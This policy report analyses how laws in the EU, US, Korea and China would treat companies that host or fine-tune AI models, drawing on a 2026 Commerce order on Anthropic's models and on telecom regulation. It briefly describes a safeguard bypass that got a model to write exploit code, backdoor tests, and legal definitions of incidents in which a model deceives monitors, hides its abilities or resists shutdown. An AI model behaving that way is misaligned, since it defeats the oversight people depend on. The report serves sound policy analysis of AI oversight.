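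Colorado's statute includes web hosting in its list of exemptions, but this helps C less than its lawyers might hope. The list exempts kinds of technology, not kinds of company, and the exemption does not apply if the technology is a substantial factor in one of the listed decisions. A company that stores a bank's website is exempt, but one that runs the model scoring the bank's loan applicants can't rely on the list. It may still avoid the statute's duties because the bank is the one using the system. Fine-tuning could change that, because Colorado's definition of a developer included anyone who intentionally and substantially modified an AI system. A drafter who copies such a list should specify that "hosting" does not include inference.

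Some legislators have proposed separate categories for the companies in between. MultiState reports that an early version of a Virginia bill set duties for "integrators", which build someone else's AI system into software they sell, and that the first version of Texas's HB 1709 covered "distributors", which sell AI systems. C might have counted as a distributor. Neither category had appeared in an enacted law when MultiState wrote.

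### South Korea's AI Basic Act

Korea's law comes closest to covering C from the start. C fits the law's second group of AI business operators, those that use AI to provide a service. C must therefore tell users in advance that its service relies on generative AI, and label the output.

After the fine-tuning, C may also be a developer if the ministry considers the change significant. The law's safety duties for the largest models depend on the cumulative computing used in training. If the computing A used counts toward the altered model's total, C might have to give the ministry the same safety documentation as A. But the duties have little force at first, because the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the law's first year.

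The table shows the results under the laws already passed. The last column lists precautions that a drafter might want but that no company in the case has a clear duty to take.

| Law | A, the foreign developer | C, serving the unchanged model | C, after fine-tuning and adding a prompt | Nobody's clear duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Evaluation, risk reduction, security, incident reports, a representative in the EU | Probably nothing for a bare interface; transparency duties for a branded chat service | The same, unless the prompt gives the system a high-risk purpose | Checking A's compliance before serving the model; testing the altered weights |
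| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Reports on new models and on incidents; a safety framework if A is large enough | Nothing | Probably nothing | Reporting on the altered model, or on incidents that only C sees |
| Korea's AI Basic Act | Safety documentation, if the law reaches A | Notice to users and labels on output | The same, and possibly a developer's duties | Testing the service as C configures it, unless C counts as a developer |

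### Federal bills that bind developers

Several bills in the US Congress would change how the law treats companies between developers and deployers. Any that have not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so they matter mainly as drafts that a later Congress may reuse.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* describes duties for frontier developers, the heaviest for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. For three years, the draft would also override state laws that specifically target AI model development, but not those on use or deployment.

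Serving a model looks like deployment, so a state could probably still license C. The state would have a harder time defending a license condition that C serve only models whose developers had passed certain tests, because that would regulate development indirectly. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* also raises the question of where to draw the line between development and deployment.

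In July the same two members introduced one part of the draft as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). In September LegiScan, which tracks legislation, listed no action on the bill beyond its referral to committees. The bill would license the private organisations that assess the largest developers, but the developers themselves would only have to register. A "large frontier developer" could not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without filing a statement of its address, owners and contacts and paying a fee. The penalty for failing to register would be $10,000 a day.

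The word "operate" is misleading, because the registration rule covers only companies that have trained a frontier model and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. Spending on training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation counts towards that sum, but the cost of running a model for customers does not, so a host could spend billions on inference without ever having to register.

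The bill leaves unclear whether fine-tuning makes C a frontier developer. It defines a frontier developer by the computing used to train a frontier model, including both the original run and later fine-tuning. If the total computing for the finished weights counts, C became a frontier developer by adding a tiny amount to A's work. It would then have to publish a report before serving the altered model and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million a day. If only C's own computing counts, it has none of these duties. The bill lacks the wording that supports the second reading in California's law.

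The answer also affects what the states could do. The FRONTIER Act would bar them from imposing new duties on AI developers for disclosure, outside audits or incident reports concerning catastrophic risk. For this purpose, it defines a developer much more broadly, as any entity that builds, trains or owns an AI model, unless it is "solely a deployer". While C serves A's unchanged model, it is probably solely a deployer, and a state could require it to report incidents. Once C fine-tunes the model, it is a developer and the state loses that power. On the narrower reading of "frontier developer", C would have no federal duty to report either, so changing the model would have freed it from regulation. Congress could avoid this odd result by limiting the bar to companies that have federal duties under the bill.

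The bill's emergency powers have a related flaw. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier developer's development, release or internal use of a model if there were an imminent risk of a catastrophe. A catastrophe means a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewals. The order would also apply to fine-tuned, compressed or merged versions of the model unless it provided otherwise.

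However, an order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly "acts in concert or participation" with them. American courts read similar words in injunction rules to cover accomplices but not people who act independently. A cloud company that serves a closed model under contract with its developer would probably be bound. C downloaded a public file and has no dealings with A, so the order could apply to the model on C's servers without binding C, unless fine-tuning the model had made C a frontier developer itself.

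The bill also only partly covers misaligned behaviour at a host. Its list of critical safety incidents includes a model deceiving "its frontier developer" to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. A model that deceived C's monitors would not meet that description, although the incident might count as a loss of control. C could report it voluntarily, as any member of the public could.

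Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and would let the government block the release of unsafe models. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, cites Reuters for these terms and notes that no bill text had appeared by mid-September. The power to block releases would do little about weights that are already public, and it would affect C only if the final text treated each new service as a release.

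### Bills that bind anyone who deploys a model

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the strictest measure, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026. It would ban any person or entity from developing or deploying superintelligent AI, and would pause advanced development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that firms would then have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. Some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered the bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress.

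This is close to a permit for developers, but approval before deployment could also affect C. If the department approved models, C could serve any model on the department's list, but if it approved each deployment, C would need its own approval, and perhaps another after fine-tuning. Approving each deployment would resemble an operator licence, but with the problems of approving products that change every week.

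An older U.S. Senate bill, S. 2938, shows how a broad ban can be unclear when applied to a company like C. The bill would bar any person from deploying an advanced AI system unless "that person" complied with a set of duties, but those duties fall on developers. Because C has no such duties, it could argue that it complies automatically, while a strict official could argue that it can never comply. If the official were right, C would face a fine of at least $1 million a day for deploying a system.

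### A bill that binds operators

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, is the closest of these bills to a rule for operators. Lieu's office announced it as a duty on "developers of the most powerful AI systems", in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), but the text does not require a company to have trained anything. It covers a company that meets three conditions:

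- It operates a covered AI system, or a system that incorporates one. A system is covered if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices.
- It makes the technology available to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

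Such a company would have to be able to stop inference, cut off users, suspend suspicious accounts and shut the system down. It would also have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning of it. The list of incidents is close to a definition of misaligned behaviour. It includes a system interfering with a lawful shutdown, hiding its abilities or intentions from a monitor, or pursuing a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended.

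After finding that an incident had occurred, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to use any of these controls. The company would have to preserve the weights and its records, warn users as far as practicable and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then check, for instance by inspection. The order would stay in force during an appeal, and a company that disobeyed it could be penalized up to $20 million a day.

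C would be exempt in both stages of the case, because its revenue of $80 million is far below the limit. Even a much larger host might be exempt, because the revenue must come from "such technology", which could mean each covered system separately. A company that earned $600 million by serving a dozen open-weight models might then argue that no single model brought in enough. The Secretary could close this loophole in the required annual update to the definitions, but counting all covered models together from the start would be better.

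The Kill Switch Act would not require companies to get a licence. A company could begin serving a model before anyone had checked that its controls worked, and the emergency power could be used only after an incident. But the Act shows that Congress can define an operator by what it runs and sells, regardless of who trained the model. A licensing statute could reuse the Act's first two conditions and set its own threshold.

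A federal licensing bill would also have to deal with the FRONTIER Act, if Congress passed both. The FRONTIER Act would make its own emergency orders the only way for federal officials to limit a frontier developer's deployment on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly referred to the section that sets this rule. The Kill Switch Act doesn't refer to that section, so an order under it based on imminent catastrophic risk could be unenforceable against a company that both develops and serves its models. An emergency suspension of such a company's operator licence on the same ground could also be unenforceable, so a federal licensing bill would need an express exception for suspensions.

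## Permission to serve a model in practice: China and the United States

Since August 2023, companies have needed official clearance before offering a generative AI service to the public in China. The United States has no such law, but for eighteen days in June 2026 its Commerce Department required one company, Anthropic, to get a licence before any foreigner could use its two newest models. Both governments required permission to serve a model rather than to train one, so these are the closest real examples of an operator licence. Neither government set out to create such a licence, since China's rules come from its internet regulator and deal mainly with content, and the American order was an improvised use of export law.

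### China's two routes

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to companies, including foreign ones, that use generative AI to provide text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. A company that offers a model only through an API is also a provider, according to Sabio's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide from AppInChina, which sells help with the filing. So C could not argue in China, as it might in Europe, that it has no role under the law because it offers only an API.

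The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, runs two procedures under the Measures. A company needs a full filing if it developed the model, fine-tuned it or runs its own copy. A company whose application only calls a model someone else has filed can usually complete a lighter registration instead. Sabio writes that the choice depends mainly on "who controls and operates the underlying model", which is almost the same as the test for an operator.

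| | Full filing | Registration |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs it | Companies that run their own model, a modified one or their own copy of an open one | Applications that call a filed model without altering it |
| What officials examine | Training data, the model, safety tests, filters, the live service | The application's functions, data flows, filters and protection of users |
| Who reviews it | The provincial office, then national officials | Mainly the local or provincial office |
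| Time to allow | Several months is common; no fixed limit | Several weeks to several months; no fixed limit |
| What the company must display | Model name and filing number | Model name and "online launch number" |
| Completed by 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |

In the pharmacy example, C would need a full filing to serve B's open-weight model, even if C didn't change the model. Once C had filed, the pharmacy could register instead of filing. It could still register if it wrote its own system prompt, and probably also if it gave the model a library of documents to consult, although the local office makes the final decision on that. If the pharmacy fine-tuned the model or ran a copy on its own servers, it would need a full filing. A and B would apparently have nothing to file if they only published weights, because the Measures regulate services.

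C would start at the CAC office in the province where its Chinese company is registered. It would submit papers describing the model, the data behind it, the servers that run it and the procedure for updates, along with a safety assessment that includes test results. Officials may then try the product, so C must give them working accounts. A common cause of delay is a filter that is described in the papers but is missing from the product or does not work. Many services also need a separate algorithm filing, and C would still need the ordinary permits for running a website or app.

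Training data is awkward for C, which has to state in its filing where the data came from, how the developer cleaned it and what rights the developer had to use it. C did none of that work, so it needs help from A and B, who may be abroad and have no interest in the Chinese market. Smith's scheme for deployment licences relied on this kind of pressure to make developers document their training. In China the pressure may instead keep some models out, and Sabio lists getting support from a foreign model's owner among the common difficulties.

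Registration skips most of this, but it makes the pharmacy dependent on C's paperwork. Sabio's *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration* warns against relying on a familiar brand name, because one company may have filed several models under technical names, and the version on sale may not be the one on the list. It advises applicants to get written confirmation from the model's provider and a contract that requires notice of any change.

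Internal research and services used only by a company's own staff generally fall outside both procedures. Local offices decide case by case whether the procedures apply to closed services for business customers.

Enforcement relies partly on app stores and other platforms, which may ask for the filing or registration details before they list a product. In 2026 the CAC made missing filings a target of a nationwide campaign. It can summon a company for an interview, order corrections, suspend a function or have an app or website taken down. A company that has filed must still monitor output, restrict abusive users, report serious incidents and reassess the model after a material update.

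The filing is effectively a licence, although its name suggests a notification, because officials test the product, demand repairs and can keep it off the market. Unlike the company licence described at the start, it clears a service built on a particular model. A company with four models may therefore need four filings, and each material change makes it uncertain whether the old clearance still holds.

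The system has kept working despite the number of filings. The CAC's first consolidated list contained 117 filed services. The total reached 988 by the end of June 2026, an average of nearly 29 a month since the Measures took effect. In July the CAC announced seven more for AI that runs on devices, including Apple Intelligence. These figures count only completed filings, so they exclude applicants who failed or gave up.

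### What the Chinese tests measure

The tests mostly measure content. The current national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, calls for keyword libraries, filters on the training data and tests of the model's output. The assessment covers unlawful and harmful text, discrimination, privacy, copyright and made-up facts. Unlawful text in China includes a good deal of political speech. The Measures require a security assessment for services with "public-opinion attributes or social-mobilization capability", which describes influence over people rather than technical danger.

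Some of the standard concerns the safety of the model. It requires tests for known vulnerabilities and for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. Companies must keep the computers used for training separate from those used for inference, and must plan for incidents. They also test how well the service resists prompts written to get around its rules. But Sabio's list contains no test of how well the model can break into networks or help with a pathogen, or of whether it would deceive the people monitoring it. The backdoor test comes closest to a test for deception, since a model with a backdoor can behave well during testing and badly afterwards.

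The exemption for internal use fits this purpose, because a tool that only employees see has little effect on what the public reads. But a regulator worried about misaligned behaviour would have a strong reason to inspect internal tools, because a developer's own staff may be the first people to give a new model real work.

So a drafter elsewhere could borrow more from the procedure than from the tests. But the standard's requirement for two sets of questions, one that the model must refuse and one that it must answer, is worth copying. Without the second set, an operator could pass by making its service refuse almost everything, and an authority could not measure what the public had lost.

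### The United States, from the June order to the August framework

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos that was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. On 2 June the White House issued *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), better known as Executive Order 14409, which gave officials 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking ability and a voluntary scheme for developers. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were "covered frontier models". A developer could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government would choose together.

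The order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing limited only what officials could do under the section that set up the scheme, not their powers under other laws.

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both run on the same underlying model, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had heavy safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defending computer systems.

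Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could have access to either model, inside or outside the United States. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), carrying a Bloomberg report, says the letter threatened civil and criminal penalties. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it shut both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

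Access returned in stages. On 26 June a second letter allowed Mythos 5 to be used by organisations on an attached list, including their foreign employees, and by Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick as reserving the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained banned until 30 June, when a third letter ended the licence requirement for both models. Public access to Fable 5 resumed the next day.

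OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6, but on 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. OpenAI said it limited the release at the government's request. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes an Axios report that the administration gave the "green light" for a broad launch on 8 July.

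The voluntary framework was ready by its deadline at the start of August. Officials went over it with the large AI companies on 4 August, and *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reported the same day that only participating companies would see the details. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models it covers.

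### The same weights in two services

A report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, prompted the June order. With the right prompts, Fable identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code demonstrating how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic tested weaker models on the same tasks. Several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could write the demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but anyone with the report and access to those models could check it.

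Anthropic responded to the government with a new classifier, a small AI system that reads requests and blocks some of them. It stops the technique in the report more than 99% of the time. If the classifier blocks a request to Fable, an older model answers instead. The drawback is that harmless coding requests also get blocked more often.

This supports the first premise of the case for operator licences, that much of a model's danger depends on choices made after training. Fable and Mythos had the same weights. The government let the less guarded service return first, because only a short list of known organisations would use it, and held back the more guarded one, which anybody could use. It lifted the last restrictions after Anthropic improved a filter. A licence based only on the weights could not have distinguished the two services, and could not easily have accounted for the improved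 filter.

The episode is weaker evidence about misaligned behaviour. The flaw let users misuse the model, and blocking a type of request could fix it. A filter on requests would do less to stop a model that caused harm without anyone asking it to.

### What happened to the clouds

Customers could also use Fable 5 through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The Commerce Department addressed its letter to Anthropic and appears to have sent no separate order to the cloud companies, which lost the model because Anthropic withdrew it. After the controls ended, Anthropic restored its own services first and said only that it would restore access through the three cloud services as quickly as possible.

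One letter was enough because Fable's weights are closed and Anthropic could stop every authorised service. With an open-weight model, the department would have had to find and write to each host, and it might have lacked the authority to stop them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the export rules make an exception for software that is already widely available, which would fit published weights better than a closed service. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the August framework explicitly excludes open models once their developers have released them. An operator licence would at least give officials a list of the companies serving such a model and the authority to stop them.

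Amazon hosted Fable and also found the flaw, which shows that a host with good researchers can discover problems in a model it did not train. But Amazon also develops its own models. If a licence requires operators to report flaws, some reports will concern a competitor's product, and the authority will need enough technical staff to judge them before it acts.

### Knowing who the user is

The order of 12 June was aimed at foreigners but in practice became a ban on everyone. The think tank CEPA called it unworkable. Few online services could have sorted their users by nationality, since an email address and a payment card do not establish citizenship. Anthropic later changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. HSF Kramer presumes the change was made to comply with the order.

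The second letter was much easier to carry out because it named organisations. A company that sells access to a model already knows which businesses hold accounts, and the letter let each approved organisation give access to its foreign staff. Similarly, C could obey an order to cut off a named business within minutes, but to cut off every Canadian it would have to ask the pharmacy to check passports or close the service.

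A drafter can prevent this kind of accident by matching the authority's power to exclude users with the information operators hold about them. If the authority may order an operator to exclude a class of users, the licence should require the operator to collect the information needed to identify them beforehand, despite the loss of privacy. If the legislature thinks that loss is too great, it should not give the authority that power. Otherwise an order to exclude one class of users will shut down the service for everyone, including the people it was meant to protect. In June, those people included American companies that were using the models to find and repair weaknesses in their own software.

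### Acting without notice

The security case for the order is stronger than the way it was carried out. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people. If the safeguards on Fable could fail, anyone with an account might get the same help. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, accepts that the worry about foreign military intelligence had a factual basis, though it is otherwise doubtful about the order. CEPA adds that chip controls have not kept China from training capable models, so access to the models is the next thing to control, and that China had reportedly already gained access to Mythos. The administration also says that Anthropic did not respond seriously when Amazon first raised its concerns.

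On these premises, it made sense not to give notice, because a week's warning would have given hostile users a week to exploit the flaw. But the premises do not explain why the letter left out the reasons. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the company received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass and had to work out for itself which report had prompted the order. An operator that does not know what is wrong cannot fix it, so withholding the reasons from the company prolonged both the danger and the outage.

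Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the order and that no such review was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

A statute could still let the authority suspend a service at once, but require it to give the operator its technical reasons in writing within a day or two, under a duty of secrecy if necessary. The suspension could lapse after a fixed time unless a second agency agreed to extend it. Chinese applicants, by contrast, know about the requirement before launch and can correct faults during the review, but no rule sets a deadline for the review.

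### Criteria that nobody outside can read

The main criticism of the American system is that it amounts to licensing without a law that allows it. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues that the administration now decides what standards new models must meet, who gets them early and when the public may have them, and that Congress authorised none of this. It concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that the same secret power could favour a company in which the president's family had invested, or give only one political party a new model before an election.

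The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) objects that the framework does not disclose its criteria, the companies it covers or the trusted partners. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the process "almost vibes-based" (Politico, quoted in PYMNTS). In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials had largely left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview, so the companies that know the rules are mostly the largest ones.

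"Licensing" was literally the right word for Anthropic's case in June, since the letter required a licence. OpenAI received a request with no public order behind it, but the company had watched a competitor lose its best product two weeks earlier. It is harder to say whether the arrangement since August amounts to a licence, because the framework is voluntary on its face and outsiders cannot tell what would happen to a developer that declined.

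It is reasonable to classify the test questions, because a detailed test of hacking ability could help attackers, and developers might train their models to pass it or to fall just below the threshold. Those reasons don't justify hiding who has to take the test, how long the review lasts, who decides and what follows from a bad result. Even China, whose government is not very open, publishes its technical standard and a list of the services that have passed, though its rules are less clear than they look because each province has its own forms and checklists.

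India's permission rule for AI models had no criteria and lasted two weeks. On 1 March 2024 the IT ministry advised online platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering Indian users AI models that were unreliable or still under test. The advisory did not say how to apply or how to tell whether a model was unreliable. Every language model makes mistakes, so read literally, the advisory would have required permission for all of them. Start-ups and investors protested, and a minister explained that it was meant for large platforms, not start-ups. On 15 March the ministry replaced it with a version that asked for warning labels instead of permission.

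### Going to court

The Commerce Department may not have had the power it used. American export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). Giving a foreign engineer a copy of the weights would probably count as one. But a Fable customer only sends questions and gets answers, without seeing the weights or the code.

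Harvard Law Review doubts that this counts as a release. The department explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not release it, and its rule on deemed exports excludes machine-readable object code. Mayer Brown adds that the department concluded in three opinions, published between 2009 and 2014, that using cloud software remotely is not an export. A bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests it does not already have that power. The order also relied on a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, such as China and Russia, but applied to all foreigners.

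The department's best reply is probably to point to distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to a huge number of questions. If users can extract a model's abilities this way, access is not so different from a transfer. But programmers can also laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, and the rules still do not treat object code as a deemed export. On balance, the critics' reading of existing law seems stronger. This is a good reason for a licensing statute to cover remote access expressly, rather than leave officials to fit it into a law about shipping goods.

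Hardly anyone tested these arguments in court. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the order but negotiated instead of suing. The only known lawsuit came from a customer, Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada. It sued on 23 June, and the case was still pending a week later, when the department lifted the controls. HSF Kramer suggests that other companies may also do better by cooperating, because negotiating can be faster than litigation.

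That is probably sound advice for a company, but it makes a right of appeal less useful than it seems. An operator that needs the authority's goodwill for its next model has a reason not to sue over this one, and eighteen days is too short for most lawsuits anyway. In China, Sabio's guides describe rounds of questions and corrections but do not mention an appeal. A drafter who wants courts to check an emergency suspension should therefore provide for review even if the operator does not complain. The statute could require the authority to defend the order before a judge within a set number of days, allow customers such as Legion to take part, and let the order expire if the authority does not defend it in time.

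## What telecom carrier regulation offers and where the comparison fails

A federal licensing law has covered American telephone companies since 1934. Like C in the pharmacy example, a telephone company runs equipment for customers it may know only as account holders, and it can cut off any of them.

The most direct comparison with AI comes from *Can Telecommunications Regulation Inform Emerging Regulatory Approaches To Generative AI?*, an essay for a March 2024 conference by David Lawrence, then policy director of the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division. He calls telecoms a "highly imperfect analogy" but finds several similarities. Phone networks and large models are both expensive to build and cheap to use afterwards. Both also depend on companies that build equipment or applications on top of them, and law enforcement has an interest in both.

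He also acknowledges differences. A phone network carries what people say, while a model produces content itself. AI also changes faster. OpenAI went from GPT-1 to GPT-4 in five years, while phone companies upgrade their networks once or twice a decade. A phone network becomes more useful as more people join it, whereas a model may improve because its developer learns from its users. And both people on a phone call get something from it, while the people who wrote the text used to train a model may get nothing.

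Lawrence likens the network to the model and its developer, so he says little about a host like C. C pays nothing for training and can rent its chips, so it is more like a reseller of phone service than like AT&T. American phone regulators have recently had the most trouble with resellers.

### Permission to enter the market

Under section 214 of the Communications Act, a carrier needs authorisation from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before it operates a line for interstate or foreign calls. The FCC can attach whatever conditions it thinks the public interest requires, as the D.C. Circuit (2023) explained in a revocation case. According to National Law Review's *FCC Proposes More Frequent Scrutiny of International Section 214 Authorization Holders*, the FCC gave all carriers blanket authority for domestic service in 1999, but withheld it from international service because of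 national security. A domestic carrier can now start without applying, but the FCC can still take its authority away.

The FCC has revoked the authority of carriers with Chinese state owners. It gave China Telecom Americas sixty days to stop its services, according to the Benton Institute's *FCC Revokes China Telecom America's Telecommunications Services Authority*. It also revoked the authority of China Unicom Americas, which had failed to dispel the FCC's security concerns, and the Ninth Circuit upheld that decision over one judge's dissent in *China Unicom (Americas) Ops. v. FCC* (2024). FDD (2026), a national security think tank, argues that the FCC could now revoke the blanket authority of every company on its Covered List, a list of suppliers it considers a security risk, without reviewing each company separately.

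The European Union went further than the FCC. A 1997 directive let member states require individual licences in many cases, and each state had its own procedures and fees. The Authorisation Directive of 2002 replaced most of this with a general authorisation, in which the law sets the same conditions for everyone. A company may have to notify the regulator but can start without waiting for a decision. Governments still grant individual rights to radio frequencies and telephone numbers, which they have to ration. Regulators can stop a company that seriously or repeatedly breaks the conditions, and can take urgent measures against a threat to public safety. Under the present code, those urgent measures can last up to three months and be extended once for the same length of time.

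The EU made this change to get more competitors into markets that state monopolies had dominated, and to let companies work across borders without a new application in each country. This is a good argument against licensing every AI host, since operators use no scarce public resource and a government can correct most of what goes wrong with an ordinary chatbot afterwards. The argument is weaker for a model that is very good at breaking into computers, because the damage could come before the regulator sends a first warning. A drafter could copy the FCC's split between domestic and international service by setting general conditions for most models and requiring individual permission for covered ones. The United States could one day have the problem Europe had before 2002, with C needing a separate operator licence from each state.

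### Equal terms and standard connections

A common carrier must serve everyone on equal terms. Ramzanali (2026) traced the history of this duty for a Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of Asad Ramzanali*. Samuel Morse's telegraph company promised in 1846 to serve customers in order of arrival, "without regard to sex, wealth, or station", though government messages could go first in a great emergency. New York made the principle law in 1848. Connecticut extended its telegraph statutes to telephones in 1879 by adding "or telephone" after each mention of the telegraph. Ramzanali wants Congress to consider a similar rule for AI companies, mainly to protect competition.

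For decades, equal service did not give customers the right to connect their own equipment to the telephone network. According to Lawrence, AT&T's Bell System controlled more than 85% of local service, 85% of long-distance service and 82% of the equipment market before its breakup. It barred customers from attaching other companies' devices to its lines, including the Carterfone, which connected a two-way radio to a telephone. In 1968 the FCC struck down the ban, although AT&T could still keep out devices that harmed the network. AT&T then made customers use a protective connecting device until the FCC set up a registration programme in the 1970s, which let any equipment that passed a technical test use a standard jack.

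Lawrence reports that the number of equipment makers nearly doubled between 1967 and 1972, and he credits the change with products such as the answering machine and the computer modem. The breakup had a similar effect. The local Bell companies bought 92% of their equipment from AT&T's own manufacturer in 1982, but only 58% in 1986.

A common format for requests is the nearest thing AI has to a phone jack. Many hosts of open-weight models already accept requests in OpenAI's format, so a customer can often switch hosts by changing an address and an access key. If the pharmacy can move to another licensed operator in an afternoon, the licensing authority can suspend C without stranding the pharmacy's customers, and may be less reluctant to do it.

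A phone call sounds much the same on any carrier, but AI operators use different serving stacks, so a pharmacy that moved its assistant to another operator would have to test it again. If only one company serves a closed model, its customers cannot change operators without also changing models.

### Wiretaps, and security with many carriers

Lawrence thinks the phone industry shows that AI can be secured even if many companies offer it, as long as both governments and companies invest in security. The three largest American mobile networks together receive thousands of requests a day from law enforcement, and smaller carriers get them too. The carriers have service centres for this work and standard ways of reporting data, and the police have learned to deal with each company's technology. Congress has set out in law what officials can ask for and when a judge must approve.

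One of the laws he cites is the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA). It requires carriers to design their networks so that they can pick out one customer's communications and hand them to the police under a court order or other lawful authority. The police cannot dictate the design, and a carrier does not have to decrypt a message if only the customer has the key.

An operator licence could easily include a duty like this. C normally handles questions and answers as readable text, so it would mostly need trained staff and a standard way to respond. But Lawrence's evidence concerns a simpler job than safety monitoring. The police usually give a carrier a name or number to look up, whereas a licence aimed at misuse would require C to find the suspect itself. There may be no suspect for misaligned behaviour, because no customer asked for it.

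Lawrence sees part of this problem, and expects cooperation on AI to concentrate on detecting and blocking malicious users. His best example of detection is some internet companies' voluntary screening of messages for child sexual abuse images. Much of this compares files with known images, which is far easier than recognising a new kind of fraud or a model that is hiding something. He also discusses open-weight models, but the comparison with carriers is weaker there, because the police can deliver an order to a carrier's office but may never learn about someone who runs downloaded weights at home.

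An attack that became public after Lawrence's essay has also weakened his example. Beginning in 2021, a Chinese state-sponsored group called Salt Typhoon broke into at least eight American carriers. Ramzanali testified that it reached the systems carriers use to answer wiretap requests, which let it locate users and intercept the calls and texts of prominent people, including presidential candidates. The group relied largely on stolen credentials and known flaws that carriers had not fixed. In January 2025 the FCC required carriers to secure their networks, but in November it replaced that requirement with voluntary commitments.

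Many carriers can cooperate with the police and still be insecure. If a licence requires C to keep searchable logs for investigators, or to give officials a way to shut down a model remotely, spies and criminals will want to get into those systems too. A drafter who adds such a duty should add security rules for it in the same clause.

### A register that other carriers enforce

The telecom rules that would suit C best are those against robocalls, which are automated calls with a recorded or artificial voice. Many robocalls are legal, such as school closure notices, but many are fraudulent. Small internet-calling companies, some of which own little equipment, can put enormous numbers of these calls on the network.

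Every company that carries voice calls in the United States must file an entry in the FCC's public Robocall Mitigation Database. The entry identifies the company, certifies how far it has adopted technology for authenticating caller ID, and describes its plan for stopping illegal calls. Other carriers may accept calls directly from a company only if it is in the database, so they must refuse its traffic if the FCC removes it. Since most calls have to cross another company's network, removal effectively puts a company out of the voice business.

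The FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026), a set of proposals from July, describes how the FCC removes companies from the database. For most defects, the FCC sends a notice, then an order with 14 days to respond, and then removes the company. For wilful violations, it sends one notice with a 10-day deadline, which it proposes to cut to five days. A removed company can return only if two FCC bureaus agree.

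The database had over 11,000 filings in July 2026, and the FCC had removed more than 1,400 since January 2025. It removed most of these in August 2025, with 185 on one day and 1,203 on another. More recently, the FCC (2026) removed 14 companies on 2 September and gave other carriers two days to start blocking them.

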